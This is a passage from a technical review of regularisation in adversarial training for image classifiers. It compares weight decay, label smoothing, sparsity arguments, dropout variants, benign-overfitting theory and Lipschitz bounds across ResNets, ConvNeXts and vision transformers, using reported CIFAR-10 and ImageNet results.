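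The study saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during such a collapse. Within one of these intervals, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The study also tested weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but the network lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back. Weight decay probably doesn't either, because in a normalised layer it shortens the weights without changing their direction, but this is an inference, since the study did not vary weight decay.

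Its remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. The resets are added to a one-step training method that also penalises differences between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without resets, while with resets none collapsed and the four averaged 50.5%. The resets help much less in plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts as well.

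The study's reference scores also show that defences remain difficult to compare. Standard multi-step training of a ResNet-18 scored 44.3% under AutoAttack, and 50.5% with averaged weights. Pang and colleagues had reached 48.5% with a ResNet-18 without averaging. The four-point gap between the two versions of this baseline without averaging is larger than the differences between many of the defences in the study.

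### Label smoothing inside adversarial training

Fu and colleagues trained a network with heavy label smoothing and no adversarial training, and the robustness it gained disappeared under stronger attacks. In adversarial training, the gain from label smoothing is much smaller but seems mostly real. Pang and colleagues tried smoothing strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. The best strength raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 49.2% on a ResNet-18 and from 52.2% to 53.0% on a WRN-34-10, with no loss of clean accuracy.

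They also ran PGD on the ResNet-18 with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, using both the cross-entropy loss and a margin loss. At a smoothing strength of 0.2, accuracy rose by 0.6 points under cross-entropy and by 0.35 under the margin loss. At 0.4, it rose by 0.65 points under cross-entropy but fell by 0.1 under the margin loss. The apparent benefit of the stronger smoothing therefore came from the weakness of the cross-entropy attack. Even the gain at 0.2 was only about a tenth of the gain from a better weight decay coefficient.

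In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that uniform smoothing is poorly targeted because robust overfitting comes mainly from a minority of difficult training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. An adversarially trained network could reach nearly 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on them, but about 0% if it had not. It had memorised those images without learning anything that generalised to similar ones. Most of this memorisation happened after the learning rate dropped, when robust test accuracy also began to fall.

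Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, even though it left a fifth less training data. It also lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images and smooth their labels more. After 90 epochs, each image has a difficulty $d_i$ between 0 for the easiest and 1 for the hardest. The training target then becomes

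$$q_y=1-s_{\max}\,d_i,\qquad q_k=\frac{s_{\max}\,d_i}{K-1}\quad\text{for each wrong class } k .$$

The easiest image keeps an unsmoothed label, and the hardest image's label is smoothed by $s_{\max}$. The control smoothed every image's label equally, at the same average strength. WRN-28-10 networks were tested at 8/255 with PGD and with adaptive auto attack (A³), which is stronger than PGD but is not the same as AutoAttack.

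| Dataset | Attack | No smoothing | Uniform | By difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 56.4% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | A³ | 51.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 31.8% | 32.3% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | A³ | 27.4% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| SVHN | PGD | 52.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| SVHN | A³ | 35.2% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 36.5% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| STL-10 | A³ | 33.1% | 32.1% | 34.8% |

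Uniform smoothing is a good control for this experiment. On CIFAR-10, it added 0.2 points under the stronger attack, A³, while smoothing by difficulty added 2.2, so the benefit came from giving more of the smoothing to the hard images. The SVHN results need more caution because smoothing by difficulty added almost 24 points under PGD but fewer than seven under A³. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from making PGD less effective, and an even stronger attack might reduce the remaining gain further.

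The benefit also shrinks when the training method already limits overfitting. Smoothing by difficulty added only 0.6 points when combined with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains against small harmful changes to both the weights and the image.

### Activation functions, normalisation parameters and width

The best coefficient depends on the rest of the network and can change with the activation function. Pang and colleagues replaced ReLU in a ResNet-18 with seven alternatives. Four of them, ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh, did much worse with the usual weight decay of 0.0005, so the researchers trained those with 0.00005. Even then, accuracy under PGD was between 49.1% and 52.1%, compared with 53.6% for ReLU.

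They concluded that networks trained on CIFAR-10 seem to do better with activations that never output negative values. The evidence is weak because the four functions were trained with a tenth of the weight decay and might have done better with a value in between. Leaky ReLU, which also outputs negative values but was trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, was only 0.3 points behind ReLU.

Batch normalisation's parameters could explain why these functions need less decay. If training shrinks both the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, the input to the activation function gets smaller. ReLU's output shrinks in proportion, and the next normalisation can remove the change. Tanh is nearly linear near zero, so smaller inputs make the whole network closer to linear and less able to fit the data. This explanation holds only if weight decay was applied to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which Pang and colleagues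 do not specify. It is also incomplete, because Softplus becomes nearly linear for small inputs too, yet it worked well with a decay of 0.0005.

Rice and colleagues left biases and batch normalisation parameters out of their penalties, and called this the proper method. Two experiments with the same penalty coefficient can therefore penalise different parameters. Neither group trained the same network both ways, so the size of the effect on robustness is unknown.

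The order of the layers also matters. In a pre-activation network such as Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18, normalisation comes before each convolution. The first convolution in a block feeds into the next normalisation, so it is scale-invariant. The second adds its output directly to the block's input, so the length of its weights determines how much the block contributes. Decay can therefore weaken the block by shrinking the second convolution's weights, whereas shrinking convolution weights in an ordinary ResNet would not have this effect.

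Making a network wider improves robustness but doesn't prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their wide residual network, the best robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final one from 51.4% to 48.8%, which still left a gap of seven points. Weight decay can change the apparent value of width. In one of Pang and colleagues' comparisons using TRADES, doubling the width lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0 point with a decay of 0.0002 and raised it by 0.6 points with 0.0005. (*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) recommends adjusting a coefficient to the network's width, but that coefficient multiplies the robustness penalty in the loss and is not weight decay.)

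It is harder to tell whether wider or deeper networks need a different amount of decay, because the best coefficient also depends on the length of training. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues' best fixed coefficient was 0.0021 for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and 0.0005 for the WRN-28-10. In their other runs with the same WRN-28-10, the best value ranged from 0.0028 after 100 epochs to 0.0003 after 300, a larger difference than the one between networks.

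Depending on the optimiser, a commonly used weight decay coefficient can have almost no effect. Pang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 reached 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with AdamW, compared with 48.5% when trained with gradient descent with momentum. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for AdamW. If they also kept their default weight decay of 0.0005, and the optimiser multiplied it by the learning rate as is usual, the decay shrank the weights by one part in 20 million at each step, or about 0.2% over the whole run, so the AdamW network trained with practically no weight decay.

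## Weight decay in adversarially trained transformers and ConvNeXts

In adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a well-chosen weight decay coefficient adds several points of robust accuracy. Results for transformers are less consistent. One group made a transformer more robust on ImageNet by raising the usual coefficient tenfold, while another group's networks became much less robust after the same increase. The two groups also used different learning rates, starting weights and image augmentation, which may explain most of the disagreement.

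### Two experiments on ImageNet

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, looked for the best way to adversarially train XCiT, a transformer variant. The usual recipe for transformers combines a weight decay of 0.05 with heavy augmentation: mixup, CutMix, random distortions such as rotation, and blanking out part of the image. They trained with one-step attacks at a perturbation limit of 4/255, the most common on ImageNet, and changed the recipe one part at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

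| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Attack limit grows over the first ten epochs | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| Light augmentation only | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 72.3% | 41.8% |

The tenfold increase in weight decay added three points of robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues had chosen a decay of 0.5 after testing seven values on a smaller XCiT with 100 of the ImageNet classes. Under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, that network was 42.0% accurate with a decay of 0.5, and between 38.7% and 40.9% accurate with the other six values. Its clean accuracy was also highest at 0.5. Gradient masking is an unlikely cause of the gains on the full dataset, because the gradient-free Square Attack caused no errors on the images that the network still classified correctly after the other attacks.

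In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started from networks already trained normally on ImageNet. They kept the heavy augmentation and trained adversarially for 50 epochs with two-step attacks. They tested weight decay on a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Both had a convolutional stem, which replaces the usual step of cutting the image into patches with a few small convolutions. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255.

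| Setting | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.005 | 44.0% | 47.2% |
| Weight decay 0.05 (default) | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 37.2% | 27.5% |
| No label smoothing | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| Label smoothing 0.1 (default) | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 44.2% | 47.3% |

Singh and colleagues write in their main text that varying these settings around the defaults has no impact on robustness, but for weight decay this is true only of the reduction. The tenfold increase lowered the ViT's robustness by almost seven points and the ConvNeXt's by 20.

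Label smoothing changed the results by at most 0.2 points, or ten of the 5,000 test images, which is too little to count as an effect. One reason may be that the Mixup and CutMix augmentation blends labels, so many of the training targets were already soft.

### Equal coefficients and unequal decay

AdamW's decay depends on the learning rate $\eta$ as well as the coefficient $\lambda$, and the two groups used different peak learning rates.

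| Experiment | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, usual value | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 1 part in 40,000 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, best value | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 part in 4,000 |
| Singh and colleagues, default | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 part in 20,000 |
| Singh and colleagues, highest value | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 part in 2,000 |

At Singh and colleagues' learning rate, a weight decay coefficient of 0.25 would shrink the weights as fast as Debenedetti and colleagues' best setting did. Singh and colleagues tried 0.05 and 0.5 but nothing in between, so they could have missed a gain.

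The starting weights probably matter more. If the gradient left a weight alone for the whole run, decay would multiply it by about

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t\eta_t\Big).$$

Singh and colleagues used batches of 1,392 images for their other small networks. With the same batch size, 50 epochs take about 46,000 steps, and the learning rates over all those steps add up to about 23. Weight decay alone would then shrink a weight to 89% of its starting value with a coefficient of 0.005, to 32% with 0.05, and to 0.001% with 0.5. With 0.5, almost nothing from the ordinary training remains unless the adversarial training keeps rebuilding it.

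Losing those weights would reduce robustness. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with light augmentation, starting from a trained network instead of random weights raised robust accuracy by 9.9 points for this ViT and 4.6 points for this ConvNeXt. With heavy augmentation, a ConvNeXt that started from random weights failed to train. This could explain why the strong decay harmed the ConvNeXt most.

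Debenedetti and colleagues started from random weights, so weight decay had no earlier training to erase. Their runs were also longer, and by the same calculation their best setting applied about three times as much total decay as the setting that badly damaged Singh and colleagues' networks. The total amount of decay therefore can't explain the difference by itself. Decay may have erased the earlier training in Singh and colleagues' networks, but this is only an inference, because they did not report how the weights changed.

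### Augmentation as a substitute for weight decay

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay helped because they had removed the heavy augmentation. This is reasonable, since both techniques make it harder for a network to fit its training images closely, and a network may need only one of them. Singh and colleagues kept the augmentation and gained nothing from more decay, which is consistent with this explanation.

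The small XCiT provides some further support. Heavy augmentation lowered its clean accuracy from 66.8% to 56.6% and its robust accuracy from 39.2% to 35.4%. A network that loses accuracy on both clean and adversarial images is probably underfitting, and stronger decay would make underfitting worse.

Results from training with random starting weights and light augmentation also agree with the idea. With a weight decay of 0.05, Singh and colleagues reached 37.1% robust accuracy with ConvNeXt-T and 31.8% with ViT-S, both using ordinary patches. With a weight decay of 0.5, Debenedetti and colleagues reached 44.4% and 37.9% with the same two designs. But Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 110 epochs rather than 50, which could account for much of the gap.

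A proper test of the augmentation explanation would combine each level of augmentation with each level of decay. Debenedetti and colleagues did not report heavy augmentation with a decay of 0.5, and Singh and colleagues did not report light augmentation with 0.5. PoolFormer, which has a transformer's layout but uses average pooling in place of attention, is also a counterexample. Its training collapsed at 0.5 even with light augmentation, so Debenedetti and colleagues had to train it at 0.05. The augmentation explanation may be right, but the difference in starting weights explains the two sets of results equally well.

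Overfitting also seems to be a smaller problem on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so there is less of it for weight decay to reduce. When Singh and colleagues extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs, robust accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.7 points in all six networks they tested. In contrast, Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost robustness when trained for too long.

XCiT's result is harder to apply to other transformers because its architecture is unusual. Its attention compares features instead of patches, and neighbouring patches exchange information through small convolutions. It also rescales the queries and keys to unit length, so shrinking the query and key weights can't flatten the attention as it can in an ordinary ViT. Shrinking them only lets them change direction faster. Raising the decay from 0.05 to 0.5 increases how far they turn per step from about 0.4 to 1.3 degrees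 at the peak learning rate, according to the equilibrium formula for scale-invariant weights, $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried their recipe on DeiT-S, which has the ordinary ViT design, and its robust accuracy rose from 32.7% to 37.9%. They changed the augmentation, the attack schedule and the weight decay together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from weight decay.

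### Twenty architectures on CIFAR-10

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures with AdamW and PGD at 8/255. To measure the effect of removing weight decay, they retrained two of them without it: PVTv2, a transformer that works at several resolutions, and CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention.

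| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 0.05 | 76.0% | 38.2% |
| PVTv2 | none | 77.0% | 36.7% |
| CoAtNet | 0.05 | 77.7% | 39.9% |
| CoAtNet | none | 75.6% | 37.8% |

These transformers lost one and a half to two points when weight decay was removed altogether. Pang and colleagues' wide residual networks lost almost six points when the coefficient was cut to a fifth of its best value. The transformers therefore seem less sensitive to decay, although two networks are a small sample and the decay was weak to begin with.

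The decay was also unequal across the 20 architectures. Liu and colleagues describe their training settings as aligned and used a coefficient of 0.05 throughout, but the learning rate was 0.001 for the convolutional networks and 0.00025 for some of the transformers. The shrinkage per step was therefore

$$0.001\times0.05=5\times10^{-5}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.00025\times0.05=1.25\times10^{-5}.$$

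Over 100 epochs, decay alone would shrink a weight in a convolutional network to about 38% of its starting value, and a weight in a transformer, at the lower learning rate, to 78%. Some of the differences between architectures could come from this difference in shrinkage, or directly from the learning rate.

The comparison was mainly meant to show whether robustness against one kind of attack extends to others. All 20 networks were trained against L∞ attacks only. Liu and colleagues then tested them with L∞ attacks at 8/255, L2 attacks at 1.5 and L1 attacks at 40. An L1 limit restricts the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The worst-case score again requires a correct answer under every attack.

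| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ | PGD, L2 | PGD, L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | 77.7% | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| Mixer | 62.9% | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| Wide residual network | 89.5% | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
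| ResNet | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The ResNet did better than the ViT against the attack it had trained on and far worse against the other two. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit to the L∞ attack. This is different from robust overfitting. At the end of training, the wide residual network was only 2.8 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

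The table's ranking does not cleanly separate transformers from convolutional networks. The convolutional VGG did slightly better than Swin, and CvT, a transformer that includes convolutions, came last of the 20. The training loss also affects the results. The ResNet's worst-case score rose from 14.3% to 21.6% when Liu and colleagues trained it with TRADES.

Patch size mattered almost as much as the choice of architecture family. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from four pixels wide to one, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, but its worst-case score fell from 33.5% to 21.1%. A transformer with one-pixel patches therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make the network focus on fine local texture.

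### The argument from sparse weights

Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that most of the weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For a family $\mathcal F$ and training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$R(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big],$$

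where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If a family can fit random labels well, a good score on the training set is weaker evidence that the network will do well on new images.

Consider linear classifiers with $\|w\|_p\le\Theta$, for images with $d$ pixel values. An L∞ attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the largest value of $\|w\|_1$ that the constraint allows is $\Theta\,d^{\,1-1/p}$. The attack therefore adds at most

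$$\varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}$$

to the complexity. A lower bound of the same form shows that the dependence on $d$ is real. If the constraint is on the L2 norm, the factor $d^{\,1-1/p}$ is $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. If it is on the L1 norm, the factor is 1. Limiting the L1 norm therefore removes the penalty for having many pixels, and an L1 limit tends to produce sparse weights.

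Liu and colleagues extend this to a simplified transformer block, $f(x)=W\phi(Ax)$, where $A$ stands for the attention layer, $W$ for the MLP and $\phi$ for the activation function. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ limit the L1 norms of $A$ and $W$, their bound on robust test error includes the term

$$\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

with $\gamma$ for the required margin. They then measured sparsity in the trained networks as the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest one. It was 0.65 for the ViT and 0.15 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Inside CoAtNet, the attention weights were the sparsest and the convolution weights the least sparse. They conclude that attention makes weights sparse, and that sparse weights make robustness carry over to other attacks.

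The theory does not match the results it is meant to explain. Its extra term comes from an L∞ attack, but the ResNets did best against L∞ attacks. An L2 attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which can reach $\varepsilon\Theta$ under either constraint, so limiting the L1 norm has no advantage. In the earlier example with one strong pixel and a hundred weak ones, the sparse classifier tolerated a larger L∞ change but a smaller L2 change than the one that used every pixel. Liu and colleagues' transformers have the opposite pattern.

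The proof also replaces attention with a fixed linear layer. In a real transformer, the proportions in which patches mix depend on the image, so an attacker can change them. With the layer fixed, the theorem does not distinguish attention from convolution. It also gives only an upper bound on error, so a network with a higher bound may still have a lower error.

A small L1 norm is not the same as sparsity either, since halving every weight halves the norm without making the weights any sparser. The sparsity measure also depends heavily on the single largest weight. Among a million weights drawn from a normal distribution, the largest will be about five standard deviations from zero, and about 4% of the weights will be smaller than 1% of it. Adding one weight of 100 standard deviations raises that share to 68%.

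### Tests of the sparsity explanation

If sparsity explained robustness across attacks, sparser networks should have higher worst-case scores. Liu and colleagues' sparsity figures for 13 of the 20 architectures have a rank correlation of 0.67 with those scores, but most of the correlation comes from four networks (ResNet, PreActResNet, ResNeXt and CeiT) with low values on both measures. Among the other nine, the correlation is about 0.05. BoTNet is the sparsest of the 13, at 0.77, but has the lowest worst-case score of those nine. The Mixer has a sparsity of only 0.22 but a higher worst-case score than five of the others.

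Changing sparsity directly had little effect on worst-case scores. An L1 penalty raised the ResNet's score by about two points, while some transformers were 10 to 20 points ahead. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy, and the result depended strongly on its size. Liu and colleagues present removing weight decay as a way to make PVTv2 and CoAtNet less sparse, but doing so lowered the models' worst-case scores by 0.5 and 2.0 points, respectively.

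They also built versions of CoAtNet with different numbers of attention stages. The version with three attention stages had a worst-case score of 30.3%, compared with 30.0% for two, 26.7% for one and 27.6% for none. Attention seems to help a little, but the version with only convolutional stages still scored almost twice as high as the ResNet, so something else in CoAtNet's design or training must account for most of its advantage.

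On ImageNet, the ViT's worst-case score was 24.8% and a ResNet-101's was 20.1%, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-10. Their sparsity figures were also close, at 0.95 and 0.92. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied datasets make weights sparser. This agrees with their theory, but more training images could also narrow the gap for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

Singh and colleagues found a way to make robustness carry over to attacks not used in training, without adding attention. They trained their networks against L∞ attacks limited to 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same limit, at an L2 limit of 2 and at an L1 limit of 75. The isotropic ConvNeXt in the table has the layout of a ViT but uses convolution instead of attention.

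| Network | Input stage | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patches | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patches | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional stem | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| ViT-S | patches | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

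The convolutional stem added at least ten points against L2 attacks in every design and about as much against L1 attacks, while increasing the number of weights by at most 3.3%. With the stem, the isotropic ConvNeXt was about as robust as the ViT to these two attacks, which were not used in training, so attention is not necessary for this kind of generalisation. Attention may help more in larger networks, since with about 88 million weights and a convolutional stem, the ViT scored 56.3% against L2 attacks and the ConvNeXt 49.1%. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem works.

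Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found another kind of sparsity, in the gradient. When they adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 after ordinary ImageNet training, 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting those weights to zero in the trained network lowered accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while setting a random 5% to zero lowered it only to 39.5%.

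This sparsity concerns which weights adversarial training changes, and most of the other weights can be far from zero. Wang and colleagues also found it in a convolutional network, so it does not explain why transformers would be special. When they trained only the most important weights of a ViT-B and froze the rest, it was slightly more robust than after full training. Weight decay can't act on frozen weights, so the ViT-B reached this robustness without decay on more than 95% of its weights.

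### Dropout and its relatives in adversarial training

Dropout can weaken adversarial training if the attack and the weight update use different random dropout masks. PGD then builds its perturbation against a network with one set of units switched off, but the weights are updated with another set switched off, so the perturbation is less effective. Using the same mask for both steps avoids this mismatch. The same problem weakens attacks that rely on a single mask when a network keeps dropout on at test time.

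Pyramid adversarial training, a 2022 method for ViTs, uses stochastic depth and what *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls "consistent dropout". The method was meant to limit the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Singh and colleagues left stochastic depth out of their recipe, although the usual recipe for ConvNeXt includes it.

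In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), adversarial training either masks the gradients from randomly chosen attention blocks or removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. The second method trains the network on images that are partly clean and partly attacked. The study reports that both methods improve robustness. Singh and colleagues point out that it covered only CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their experiments on the full ImageNet contradicted another of its conclusions, that longer training does not help.

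*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) drops whole patches, mainly to save computation, and uses the attention scores to choose which ones. Keeping 98 of the 196 patches cuts the number of attention scores from 38,416 to 9,604. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the method was also more robust than one-step adversarial training, but they think the usual recipe, with its heavy augmentation, may have limited its results.

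### When overfitting does no harm

Regularisers are useful when fitting the training set closely harms performance on new data. Zhang and colleagues studied when an adversarially trained ViT can fit its training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

In their model, an image has $M$ patches. One patch contains the signal $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, depending on the class, and the others contain random noise. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. An attacker can move every patch by an L2 distance of up to $\tau$. The network has one attention layer and a fixed output layer, and it learns by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ is the dimension of each patch vector.

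The outcome depends on the size of the attack. In the table, $N$ is the number of training images, $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\epsilon$ is the training loss at which training stops.

| Attack size $\tau$ | What happens to attention | Condition for benign overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ | It learns to focus on the signal | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant |
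| Between that and about $\|\mu\|$ | It stays almost uniform, so the network is nearly linear | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant times $1/\epsilon$ |
| $\|\mu\|$ or more | Irrelevant | None: every classifier has at least 25% robust error |

When the condition holds, robust test error is at most

$$\exp\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. In the middle range, training also takes $M$ times as many steps. The attack cancels the difference between the signal and the noise that attention would otherwise learn from.

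The true limit is lower than $\|\mu\|$. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of length $\|\mu\|$ is about $0.71\|\mu\|$ from each, so an attacker who can move a patch that far can make the two classes look identical. No classifier can then have a robust error below 50%, so the guarantee in the middle range can hold only for attacks smaller than $0.71\|\mu\|$.

More training images make the condition easier to meet, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that long adversarial training keeps helping on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the condition. When they trained on 2 to 22 artificial images with different amounts of noise, accuracy rose sharply once $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ passed a threshold. They report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet after adding noise to the images, and with a full-sized ViT.

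The theory doesn't include weight decay, so it can't predict the best coefficient. It does suggest that decay on the query and key weights would be useless in the middle range, where attention is already almost uniform and shrinking those weights would only flatten it further. But real images don't have a single signal patch of known length, so it's hard to tell which range a standard limit such as 8/255 falls into.

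### Text transformers

The results for image transformers may not apply to transformers that process text. An attacker on text replaces or adds whole words or parts of words and can't make an arbitrarily small change to each one, so a limit such as 4/255 has no direct equivalent. The work on text-style transformers that Zhang and colleagues review is mostly theoretical and concerns adversarial training. One result, which does not involve weight decay or dropout, is about jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters to the end of a request, and in a simplified transformer, training against short strings also protects against longer ones.

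## Penalties that limit sensitivity directly

Weight decay changes a network's sensitivity to its input only as a side effect, and in a normalised layer it may have almost no effect on sensitivity. Other penalties target sensitivity directly. Some penalise how steeply the output changes at the training images. Others limit how much each layer can magnify a change, which can give a guarantee against every attack of a given size. These guarantees are usually too weak to use for large networks, especially transformers.

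### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$. An attacker can therefore raise it by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ under an L∞ limit and $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ under an L2 limit. An input-gradient penalty adds the squared length of this gradient to the training loss:

$$L+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 .$$

A Jacobian penalty does the same for the logits. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. In a linear classifier the derivative of the score is $w$, so penalising its square is ordinary L2 weight decay. In a deep network the derivative also depends on the image, so the two penalties are no longer equivalent. They also differ in how much computation they need. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan point out in their July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*,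 that gradient penalties require repeated differentiation, which can make training computationally demanding.

A network can satisfy either penalty by rescaling its logits, without becoming more robust. Robustness depends on the margin divided by its slope, and neither penalty controls that ratio. With two classes and the logistic loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If training doubles the logits of an image whose margin was 5, the margin's gradient doubles, but the wrong class's probability falls from 0.0067 to 0.000045. The gradient of the loss becomes about 74 times smaller, although the decision boundary has not moved. A penalty on the loss gradient can therefore encourage the large logits that mask gradients. A Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness, since halving every logit halves the Jacobian and also leaves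 the boundary in place.

These penalties also limit sensitivity only at the points where training measures it, so a network can still form the kind of plateau that may explain the false robustness of heavy label smoothing. Any robustness gained this way needs testing with attacks that do not depend on the gradient at the original image.

### A bound from the layer norms

The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is the smallest $K$ for which

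$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le K\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

It is the steepest slope anywhere, including the places between training images. Finding it exactly is too expensive for a large network, but an upper bound is easy to compute. A weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, called the spectral norm and written $\sigma_1(W)$ here. ReLU never magnifies a change. If $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$ for the two inputs, then

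$$\|h_\ell-h'_\ell\|_2\le\sigma_1(W_\ell)\,\|h_{\ell-1}-h'_{\ell-1}\|_2 .$$

Applying this to each of $N$ layers in turn gives

$$K\le\sigma_1(W_1)\,\sigma_1(W_2)\cdots\sigma_1(W_N).$$

The bound can be far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by the maximum amount. Take two layers with a ReLU between them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

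Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the bound is 9. But the first coordinate is tripled by the first layer and halved by the second, while the second coordinate is halved and then tripled. The true constant is therefore 1.5, a sixth of the bound.

A residual block adds its output to its input, so its bound is $1+K_{\text{block}}$. A stack of 24 such blocks, each with $K_{\text{block}}=1$, therefore has a bound of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

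### From a bound to a certified radius

A bound on $K$ and the margin on one image together give a guarantee for that image. Let $m$ be the lead of the top logit over the runner-up. If the perturbation has an L2 length of $\|\delta\|_2$, the vector of logits moves by at most $K\|\delta\|_2$, and the difference between any two logits changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times as much. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

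$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

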